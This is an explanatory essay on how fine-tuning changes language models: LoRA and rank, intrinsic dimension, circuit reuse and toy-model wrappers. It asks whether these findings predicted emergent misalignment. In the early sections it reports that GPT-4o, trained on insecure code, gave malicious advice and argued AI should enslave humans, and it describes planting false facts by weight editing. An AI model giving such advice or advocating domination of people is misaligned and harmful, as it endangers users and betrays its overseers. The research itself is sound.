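# Fine-tuning as small low-rank changes to existing mechanisms, and whether this implied broad effects from narrow training data

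## What does it mean to call fine-tuning a small change to existing mechanisms?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as worked answers to questions, medical notes or computer code. Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups studied how fine-tuning changes the inside of a model and concluded that the change is fairly small. In 2025, other researchers found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can change how a model behaves on almost any subject. Whether the earlier conclusion gave reason to expect the later finding depends on what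 "small" means, and researchers have used the term in at least three senses.

### From pretrained model to assistant

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, just continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant breeders' rights and some calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had learned the fact, and fine-tuning changed how the model used it.

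Lambert distinguishes three methods that developers now combine. Instruction fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but applies it to questions paired with good answers. Preference training uses comparisons between whole answers to make the preferred kind more likely. A newer method rewards correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse or avoid harmful output. Developers mostly use the first two methods for this, showing the model good refusals and ranking harmful answers lower.

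According to what Lambert calls the elicitation view, the base model already has most of the knowledge and ability, and later training draws them out by amplifying useful behaviour. Lambert thinks this view increasingly fits only the lighter kinds of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and leading developers have since increased that proportion. Most of the research behind the "small change" view concerns light fine-tuning of modest models, so the view should not be generalised to all the training a frontier model receives after pretraining.

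### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Most of their weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying a weight matrix W by a vector x (a list of numbers) gives a new vector Wx. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every input. The vectors the model computes while making a prediction are called activations, and they change with the input text.

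*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a useful picture of how the layers fit together. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token. Every layer reads from this vector by a linear map (a matrix multiplication), computes something, and adds the result back. Attention layers, which contain many parallel units called attention heads, carry information from one token's stream to another's. The feedforward layers between them, or MLP layers, work on one token at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the running vector into scores for the next token.

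Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so its output stays there for all later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use separate subspaces without interfering with each other. A change to a single matrix may therefore affect everything downstream, or only the few components that read from the subspace that matrix writes to.

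### Directions and circuits

"Existing mechanisms" covers two sorts of thing in this literature.

One kind of mechanism is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed vector whose presence in an activation we can measure with a dot product. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the basic units of a neural network are features that correspond to such directions. Its evidence came from an image classifier, which had, for instance, units that respond to curves at a particular angle. For language models, the same idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a simple form, in which the activation for a text involving concepts C₁ to Cₙ is the sum c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ is the vector for concept Cᵢ. This is still a hypothesis, though much interpretability research assumes it.

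A trait direction is a direction that raises or lowers a general trait, such as malice or flattery, across topics. Lambert sets out the usual way of finding one. Researchers collect answers in which the model displays the trait and answers in which it does not, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Such a direction may well exist before any fine-tuning. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which simple linear classifiers could already separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in pretraining.

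The other sort of mechanism is a circuit, a small set of model components that together carry out one task. Olah and colleagues introduced the term for features and the weights that link them, but research on language models more often uses whole attention heads as the parts. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of these detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. To check this, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who. The 26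 heads could still largely do the task, although the circuit failed the team's hardest tests. The model also has backup heads that copy the name only when the regular ones are missing. A circuit is thus a good approximation to how a model does something, but its boundaries are not exact.

### A low-rank update, written out

Fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W into a new matrix W′. The update is the difference W′ − W, and its rank is one measure of how complicated it is. The simplest nonzero matrix is a column vector b multiplied by a row vector aᵀ, which has rank one. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of such products that add up to it, which is also the largest number of linearly independent columns it has.

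Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wrote a low-rank update as

W′ = W + BA

where, for a matrix W with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank of BA is then at most r. In their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, W stays frozen and training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so that at the first step the model is exactly the pretrained one. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, lets every weight change.

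With r = 1 the effect on an input is easy to follow:

W′x = Wx + b(a · x)

The row a is the read vector. Its dot product with the input measures how much of one pattern is present. The update adds the column b, the write vector, to the output in proportion to that amount. A rank-eight update is a sum of eight such read-write pairs.

The saving in numbers is large. For a square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models of about seven billion weights:

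| Update | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 | 1/2,048 (about 0.05%) |
| Rank 8 | 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 | 1/256 (about 0.4%) |
| Full fine-tuning | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 | all of it |

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the weight changes needed to adapt a model have a low "intrinsic rank", and they found that very small values of r were sufficient on the tasks they tried. This shows that some low-rank update is enough for those tasks, but not that full fine-tuning arrives at one. Full fine-tuning can produce an update of any rank up to 4,096 in this example.

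### Four claims in one phrase

Calling fine-tuning a small change to existing mechanisms can mean that the update is small in size, that it is low in rank, or that it reuses mechanisms the model already has. The first two properties concern the weights, and the third concerns the model's computation. People often add that the effects are broad, which is a claim about behaviour on inputs outside the training data and does not follow from any of the three properties.

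The size of a fine-tuning change is how far it moves the weights, measured by the largest change to any single weight or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Size is independent of rank. Adding a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 0.001 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere to a model's weights is a full-rank change that would be hard to notice in most models, while adding a matrix with a single entry of 1,000 and zeros elsewhere is a rank-one change that would probably break the model.

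A small update can also have a narrow effect. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes attempts to plant single false facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. One such fact was that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. One method was ordinary fine-tuning of one layer with a cap on how far any weight could move. The tuned model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99% of cases for the trained sentence, but in only 49% for paraphrases of it. With one wording, the model wrote that Curie worked on vaccines, and with another, that he discovered radium. Without the cap, the paraphrase figure rose to 88%, but the false answer also spread to many related subjects that should have kept the true one. So in this experiment, the size limit kept the change too narrow to be of much use.

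The same paper shows that a low-rank change can have narrow effects. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one update to one MLP matrix. They compute the update's read vector from the activations that the subject's name produces, adjusted to disturb other stored associations as little as possible. The write vector encodes the new fact. After one edit, GPT-2 XL described Curie as working in medicine under varied wordings, but still wrongly placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before. Across 7,500 edits, the model preferred the new, false answer on 96% of paraphrases. On neighbouring subjects, it preferred the true answer 75% of the time, against 78% before any editing. However, Meng and colleagues built the update by formula to be specific, so these results leave open whether ordinary training would produce a narrow low-rank change.

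The claim that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms comes in large part from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, in which Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found largely the same circuit at work before and after fine-tuning. In their case, reuse came with some effect beyond the training task, since training on arithmetic made the model better at tracking which object is in which box. Reuse can also occur without such an effect. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe a toy model that can count how often one letter occurs in a string. If it is fine-tuned to count a different letter, on strings where the new letter's count is always higher by a fixed number, say three, it can get every training example right by running its old counter and adding three. Jain and colleagues call this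 kind of change a wrapper, a small learned transformation on top of an ability that stays intact. The model's answer is wrong on strings without the fixed gap, so even though the reuse is complete, the new skill does not extend to the rest of its own task.

### Broad effects from narrow data

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began to give malicious advice and argue that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to code.

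An effect is broad in the sense that matters here if it appears on topics the training data never touched, even if it is weaker on some topics and absent from some answers or models. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect also varies within a model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured, in each model before the harmful training, how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After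 the training, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less malicious, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset.

By the end of 2024 there was evidence, of uneven quality, that fine-tuning updates could be small, that low-rank updates often sufficed, and that fine-tuned models reused mechanisms built in pretraining. These three claims did not logically imply that narrow training data would have broad effects, as the Curie edit and the letter counter show. The more interesting question is whether a well-informed person should have expected broad effects. That expectation needs two further premises: that the mechanisms available for reuse include trait directions shared by many topics, and that training on narrow bad examples shifts one of those directions more readily than it builds a response confined to the topic.

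## How few dimensions does fine-tuning need?

Developers often fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights on only a few thousand labelled examples, and it still does well on examples it has never seen instead of just memorising the training set. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argued that this is possible because a pretrained model can learn a typical language task by adjusting only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Their result inspired LoRA and provided some of the most striking figures in support of the view that fine-tuning makes only small changes to a model.

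### Training in a random subspace

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Chunyuan Li, Heerad Farkhoor, Rosanne Liu and Jason Yosinski. Write all D weights of a model as one long vector θ. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of θ. In this method, the researcher keeps the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed, draws a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and trains only a short vector z with d entries:

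θ = θ₀ + Pz

Since z starts at zero, training begins from the pretrained model. Each entry of z moves all the weights together along one random direction, and gradient descent adjusts only how far they move along each. The researcher repeats the training for many values of d. The intrinsic dimension of the task for that model is the smallest d at which the model reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%. Strictly speaking, the measured value is an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed, because a better-chosen subspace might need fewer.

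For RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-weight model from Facebook, storing P with d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used a structured random matrix that a computer can apply without storing it in full. They also gave each layer its own trainable scaling factor, counted as part of d, so that training could concentrate the change where it helped most. Their main tests were MRPC, which asks whether two sentences paraphrase each other and has about 3,700 training pairs, and QQP, which asks the same about two questions and has about 363,000. They obtained these intrinsic dimensions:

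| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 90% criterion is more lenient than it sounds. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) reports a baseline in which all the inner layers of RoBERTa-Base were frozen and only the input embeddings and final classifier were trained. It scored 82.8% on QQP, against 91.7% for full fine-tuning. Ninety percent of 91.7 is 82.5, so this model would pass the test with no change to its inner layers. On MRPC the same two scores were 68.4% and 89.3%, which puts the target at 80.4%, a little over halfway from the baseline to full fine-tuning. The small numbers in the table are the dimensions needed to get most of the way to full performance, and getting the rest of the way may take many more.

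Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell throughout pretraining, although pretraining didn't include those tasks. Easy tasks, such as judging whether a Yelp review is positive, had lower values than hard ones at every stage. Across more than a dozen public models, larger ones tended to have lower values on MRPC, though the models also differed in how they were pretrained.

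The team interpreted these results in terms of description length. Anyone who has the pretrained model can rebuild the fine-tuned one from the d numbers in z and the random seed that generates P, which together take up less than a kilobyte for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. On this reading, pretraining produces something like a code in which common language tasks have short descriptions. The team also derived a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its m training examples. The bound grows with √(d/m) and does not depend on D, which would explain why huge models do not overfit badly. But it covers only models trained inside the subspace. The team acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that ordinary gradient descent stays in such a space, though they thought experiments suggested that it does.

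### Few dimensions do not mean low rank

A low intrinsic dimension means that good solutions are plentiful. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost certainly miss any other given line but will nearly always hit a given plane. Similarly, a random 207-dimensional slice through a space of 355 million dimensions is likely to contain a good solution only if the set of good solutions is vast. A different random seed gives a different slice, which should do about as well. The method therefore doesn't single out particular directions, and a low intrinsic dimension is not evidence that fine-tuning works through a few special ones, such as trait directions.

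A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't imply a low matrix rank. Suppose training adjusts only one number (d = 1). That number multiplies a fixed random vector, and the part of the vector that belongs to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix is a grid of random numbers, which will almost certainly have full rank. A search in one dimension can therefore make a full-rank change to every matrix in the model. Conversely, a low-rank update can have many dimensions, since a rank-one update to one matrix of this size has 8,192 trainable numbers. Hu and colleagues took the idea of a low "intrinsic rank" from Aghajanyan and colleagues by analogy, so it needed separate evidence.

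There is some evidence that the choice of directions matters too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa normally, saved the weights after every epoch, and computed the main directions in which the weights had moved. They then trained the pretrained models again, letting each inner layer's weights move only within those directions, usually 32 per layer. RoBERTa-Base averaged 84.4 over eight tasks this way, compared with 85.4 for full fine-tuning and 71.1 with 32 random directions per layer.

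This is partly circular, since the directions came from a run that had already solved the task. A better test uses directions from other tasks. Zhang and colleagues built a shared subspace from all eight tasks, removed the direction for the task being tested, and trained in the remaining seven dimensions. RoBERTa-Base then averaged 75.6, compared with 60.0 in a random subspace of similar size. Different language tasks seem to share some useful directions in weight space, but 75.6 is well short of full performance, and all eight tasks are fairly similar, since each involves classifying or scoring sentences.

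### Rank one in GPT-3

Hu and colleagues tested low-rank updates directly on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020. They used WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, and MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. In each of the 96 attention layers, they adapted the query matrix, which helps determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value matrix, which helps determine what it copies from them. With rank 1, accuracy was 73.4% on WikiSQL and 91.3% on MultiNLI. With rank 64, it was 73.5% and 91.4%, differences small enough to be noise. Full fine-tuning scored 73.8% and 89.5%.

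"Rank one" here still means about 4.7 million trainable numbers, because there are 192 adapted matrices and each has a read vector and a write vector of 12,288 entries apiece. The choice of matrices also matters. Adapting the query matrices alone gave 68.8% accuracy on WikiSQL at rank 1 and only 70.0% at rank 64, so a higher rank did not make up for leaving out the value matrices. Hu and colleagues did not expect small ranks to work for every task. They thought retraining the whole model could well do better on a task in a language it had not seen in pretraining.

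They also checked whether separate training runs produce the same directions. When they compared a rank-8 update with a rank-64 update for the same matrix, the strongest read directions overlapped substantially, but the weaker ones, which they took to be mostly noise from training, did not match. Two rank-64 runs with different random seeds also had several directions in common, while two random matrices had none. This indicates that the task and the pretrained model together favour certain directions, which measuring intrinsic dimension cannot show.

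### Does the update amplify what is already there?

Hu and colleagues concluded that the update amplifies features the pretrained matrix already has but does not emphasise. This is an early version of the idea that fine-tuning strengthens what already exists in the model, so their conclusion is worth checking against their numbers.

They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of read-write pairs of decreasing strength. The read vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the write vectors. For the query matrix W in layer 48, they passed the trained update's read vectors through the original W and measured how much of the output lay along the update's write vectors, which shows how much of W already does what the update does. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with random vectors and with W's own strongest pairs. They measured size as the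 square root of the sum of squared entries, which gives 61.95 for the whole of W.

| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of W along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Part of W along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Part of W along its own strongest directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| Size of the update itself | 6.91 | 3.57 |

Dividing 6.91 by 0.32 gives the paper's "amplification factor", about 21.5. At rank 64 the factor is only about 2, which the paper attributes to most of the 64 directions being unnecessary.

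However, a large factor is weak evidence of amplification, because the factor rises as the update overlaps less with W. A random update of the same size would have a factor of 6.91/0.02, or about 345, and an update along directions missing from W would have an infinite factor.

The evidence for amplification is that the overlap is 0.32, when chance predicts 0.02 (61.95 × 4/12,288). It is about sixteen times chance, so it is clearly not an accident, but it is still very small. W's magnitude along the update's directions is only about 1.5% of its magnitude along its own four strongest pairs of directions. The update is about a ninth of the size of W and about a third of the size of those four pairs taken together. After training, nearly all of what the matrix does along the update's directions comes from the update. The update could equally be described as a new connection that roughly follows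 a faint existing one, rather than as amplification.

The measurement also covers one matrix, not the model's activations. An update might read a feature that the model already computes, write to another that it already uses, and still be new to W because W had not linked the two. A query matrix also does not write to the residual stream, where researchers usually look for trait directions. So these numbers neither support nor rule out the idea that fine-tuning amplifies a trait. As for breadth, Hu and colleagues expected each task to amplify a very different set of directions, which is nearly the opposite of many topics sharing a single direction.

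### What full fine-tuning finds

The GPT-3 results don't show whether training finds a low-rank solution when it can change every weight. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) examined this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They continued pretraining Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, with every weight free to change. At several points they subtracted the original weights, decomposed the difference, and counted the read-write pairs needed to account for 90% of the update's variance (the sum of its squared entries). Even at the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the count was 10 to 100 times the ranks people typically use for LoRA, and it rose with further training. In one query matrix, the update needed about as many pairs as the original matrix, which needed roughly 2,000 of its 4,096.

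This is strong evidence that ordinary training does not produce a low-rank update by itself, but it has two limits. Biderman and colleagues decomposed only updates from continued pretraining, and they note that instruction fine-tuning might produce lower ranks. They also found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of strengths, so the high rank could come partly from noise, with a few pairs producing most of the improvement. One could test this by keeping only the strongest pairs of a full fine-tuning update and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

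Their results suggest that at least some of the extra rank is useful. After instruction fine-tuning on programming problems, LoRA solved 36% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, at rank 16 and 42% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning reached 50%, and LoRA needed rank 256 to match it. On mathematics, LoRA at rank 64 scored 62%, close to the 64% for full fine-tuning. In continued pretraining, LoRA still trailed full fine-tuning even at rank 256. On code, it did about as well after 20 billion tokens as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion.

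Full fine-tuning and LoRA can also reach nearly the same accuracy while changing a model's weights differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared models tuned with each method, including RoBERTa models with nearly equal scores on their tasks. They decomposed each weight matrix before and after training, then compared the ten strongest directions after training with all the directions from before. In fully fine-tuned models, nearly every strong direction was a slightly adjusted version of an old one. In LoRA models, some strong directions did not closely resemble any old direction, and Shuttleworth and colleagues named these intruder dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, and in the model tuned on mathematics they had disappeared at rank 2,048.

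The team then tested what intruder dimensions do by scaling down the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model tuned on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% and removed a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general language ability. Scaling down ordinary directions of similar strength made the damage worse. At rank 16, however, the same reduction in the intruder dimensions lowered accuracy by 15%.

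An intruder dimension must be some mixture of the old singular directions, since together they span the whole space. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, an even mixture of all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each. An intruder therefore shows that training has strengthened a combination that was not previously a singular direction of the matrix, which is not necessarily a new mechanism. That combination may or may not match a feature in the model's activations, since features need not line up with the singular directions of a weight matrix.

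The result still complicates the "small change" view. Full fine-tuning can make very high-rank updates, but by this measure it mostly makes small adjustments to existing structure. LoRA adds prominent new directions, even though its updates are low-rank by design. Findings from models tuned with LoRA, including those about how widely misbehaviour spreads, may therefore not carry over to fully tuned models.

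### When a small adapter is enough

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, made it clearer when LoRA can replace full fine-tuning. John Schulman and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, searching for the best learning rate each time. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss, provided that the adapter (the trained matrices B and A) covered all the layers, especially the MLP layers, and had enough capacity for the information in the data. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity. Adapting attention alone, as Hu and colleagues did, gave worse results even with the same number of trainable parameters.

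This fits with most of what Biderman and colleagues found. A small adapter can store the information in a typical instruction dataset, but not in billions of tokens of raw code. On this account, the rank fine-tuning needs depends mainly on how much there is to learn.

Reinforcement learning needs very few dimensions. Thinking Machines found that LoRA at rank 1 matched full fine-tuning when the model learned mathematics from rewards for correct answers. They attribute this to how little information the rewards carry. In supervised training, every token of a worked answer provides information. In the simple kind of reinforcement learning they used, a whole attempt yields one score, or about one bit of information, so training can use a lot of computation and still teach the model little. Their experiment had roughly 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so training could take in at most about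 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million parameters. By the same count, the information from the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, would also fit in a low-rank adapter, though this is a prediction, not a test result.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this much further. They devised a form of LoRA that can shrink to a single trainable number. Using reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, they brought an 8-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Instructions for arithmetic could hardly fit in 26 bytes, so the model must already have had the ability, and training must have found a setting that brings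 it out. The choice of model probably helped. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen2.5 in some experiments because its pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

Here too, the existence of a solution doesn't mean that training will find it. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter with under 0.5% of the base model's parameters matched the accuracy of a model trained by reinforcement learning, for four pairs of models. Since the reinforcement-learned model served as the teacher, this shows only that a small adapter can represent the result. The results from Thinking Machines and from Morris and colleagues are stronger because the small adapter learned directly from rewards. Small adapters also seem to be enough for training on human preferences, which is closer to safety training. A survey, *Low-Rank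 Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), cites an experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on human preferences for a 7-billion-weight Llama model.

### Data that take more dimensions to learn

How many dimensions a task needs also depends on how the training data present it. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) wrote solutions to the same GSM8K problems in 14 styles. For each style, they found the smallest LoRA adapter with which Google's Gemma-3 4B reached a set training accuracy. The adapters' parameter counts are in the millions and are not comparable with the hundreds that Aghajanyan and colleagues found, partly because even the smallest adapter they tried made a rank-one update to two matrices in every layer.

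Solutions written as short programs, which a computer then ran, needed only 1.5 million trainable numbers, and ordinary step-by-step explanations from a larger Gemma model needed 2 million. Answers without working needed 5.2 billion, which is more than the model has weights, because a full-rank adapter stores two matrices for each original one. Styles that needed fewer numbers also led to better results on six test sets, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 4-billion-weight model and 0.75 for a 1-billion-weight one. This count predicted test results better than the length of the solutions or how predictable their text was to the model beforehand. Some correlation is unsurprising, since a style that makes the training problems easy to learn should usually help on similar test problems.

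The earlier finding that larger models need fewer dimensions only partly held up. With very terse solutions, the 4-billion-weight model needed 533 million trainable numbers and the smaller model needed 31 million, though the larger model also had to reach a much higher accuracy.

Prasad and colleagues also replaced half of the step-by-step explanations with ones that led to a wrong answer. The requirement rose from 2 million numbers to 257 million, and average test accuracy fell from 42% to 29%. They think the model has to use capacity to fit the contradictions because the mixture has no consistent pattern it can exploit. The insecure code that Betley and colleagues used was bad in a much more uniform way, so on the description-length view a model should need far fewer dimensions to learn it. But intrinsic dimension only measures how many dimensions are needed, not whether a change along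 them would also affect other topics.

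## Does fine-tuning reuse the circuits a pretrained model already has?

To find out whether fine-tuning reuses a pretrained model's circuits, researchers have to locate the circuit for a task in the pretrained model and compare it with the circuit in the fine-tuned one. Counting the dimensions that fine-tuning needs doesn't show which parts of the model perform the task, before or after fine-tuning. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 concluded that fine-tuning mostly keeps existing mechanisms. Later work supports this for tasks the pretrained model could already do, but the evidence is less clear for tasks it did badly.

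### Keeping track of boxes

Prakash and colleagues tested whether Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, could keep track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box, but the unfinished sentence names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding matching text and copying what comes next.

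The study compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that chatbot users had shared. Goat-7B learned arithmetic through LoRA, and FLoat-7B learned the same arithmetic through full fine-tuning. Arithmetic has no obvious connection to the box questions, but both arithmetic models got 82% of them right, compared with 66% for Llama-7B.

The team used path patching to find Llama-7B's circuit. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a scrambled one with different objects, labels and question. Then they ran the normal prompt again, but replaced the signal along one path between two components with its value from the scrambled run. If the probability of the right answer fell sharply, that path mattered. They started with the attention heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards through the heads that feed into them. This gave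 90 heads. After dropping those that contributed less than 1%, they had 72, counting a head again if it acts at more than one token. The model has 1,024 heads in total.

The circuit works in four steps. Five heads appear to gather information about the part of the list where the box is first mentioned. Twenty heads at the box's letter in the question detect the correct object's position in the list. Seven heads pass this position to the last token, and 40 heads use it to find the object and copy its name. The team tested the role of position by moving activations between prompts. When the position heads' activations came from another prompt that asked about its third box, the model tended to name the third object in the original prompt's list, even though the two prompts had different boxes and objects.

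They then tested whether these 72 heads could do the task alone in each model. They replaced the output of every other head with its average but left all the MLP layers running. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Llama-7B's 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
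| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (full) | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about 1% or less, so the original circuit clearly still works after fine-tuning. But the faithfulness figures overstate how complete the reuse is. If the original circuit had not improved, it would still have scored 66/82, or 0.80, in the arithmetic models. The original circuit alone accounts for 7 points of the 16-point gain in Goat-7B and 6 in FLoat-7B, so more than half of the improvement depends on heads outside it.

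When the team searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each. Each circuit included only 54 of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit. Some of the difference in size may come from the procedure. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include, and the team started from 200 heads in the arithmetic models and only 90 in Llama-7B. The extra heads fall into the same four groups and, where the team could identify a function, perform the same functions. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the same method but used more heads to implement it.

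Some of these heads may have been able to do the task before fine-tuning. When the team kept only Goat-7B's 175 heads active in the original Llama-7B, accuracy rose from 66% to 77% without any change to the weights. They suspect that some of the heads they turned off had been pushing the model away from the right answer. The size of the gain depends on which heads stay active, since FLoat-7B's heads raised accuracy only to 69%.

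The team ran Llama-7B and an arithmetic model on the same prompt and copied the output of one group of heads from the arithmetic model into Llama-7B to see which step had improved. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object's name alone raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic model's accuracy. The two models therefore still represent the information in compatible ways. Training may not have changed those heads themselves, because their output also reflects any improvements in earlier layers. The team also took the heads from the larger circuits, so the test doesn't separate old heads from new ones.

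Prakash and colleagues concluded that if developers build base models responsibly, there is much less risk that fine-tuning will introduce new biases or dangerous behaviour. This goes well beyond their evidence, which came from one task in three fine-tuned models. They acknowledged that they would need to study more tasks and models to know whether the result is typical.

### Wrappers in toy models

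Nobody knows exactly what abilities pretraining has produced in a real language model, so Jain and colleagues used toy models whose abilities they had chosen. Some were compiled models, made with Tracr, a software library that translates a short program, such as one that counts the letter a, directly into transformer weights. Others were transformers with about 3 million weights, trained to count letters in strings generated by a formal grammar.

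They then fine-tuned these models to count b instead. An old ability is strongly relevant if a simple transformation of it solves the whole new task, and weakly relevant if the transformation works only on the training examples. A model that relies on a fixed gap between the two counts is using a weakly relevant ability, which is the case in which a wrapper forms.

The compiled counter's accuracy depended heavily on its fine-tuning data. When every fine-tuning string had the fixed gap, the model, trained at a moderate learning rate, got 98.3% of strings with the gap right but only 0.2% of strings without it. When a fifth of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern, accuracy on strings without the gap rose to 97%. Among the grammar-trained models, those that had often counted b in pretraining learned the real task as long as some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern, while those that had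 rarely counted it mostly relied on the gap.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the old ability was still there by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They picked the neurons whose removal should most help the old task. In grammar-trained models that had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new skill. In a compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. This is good evidence for a wrapper, since such a small deletion could hardly rebuild a lost ability. They also found that a simple linear classifier could often read the number of a's from the activations of a model that no longer gave it as its answer.

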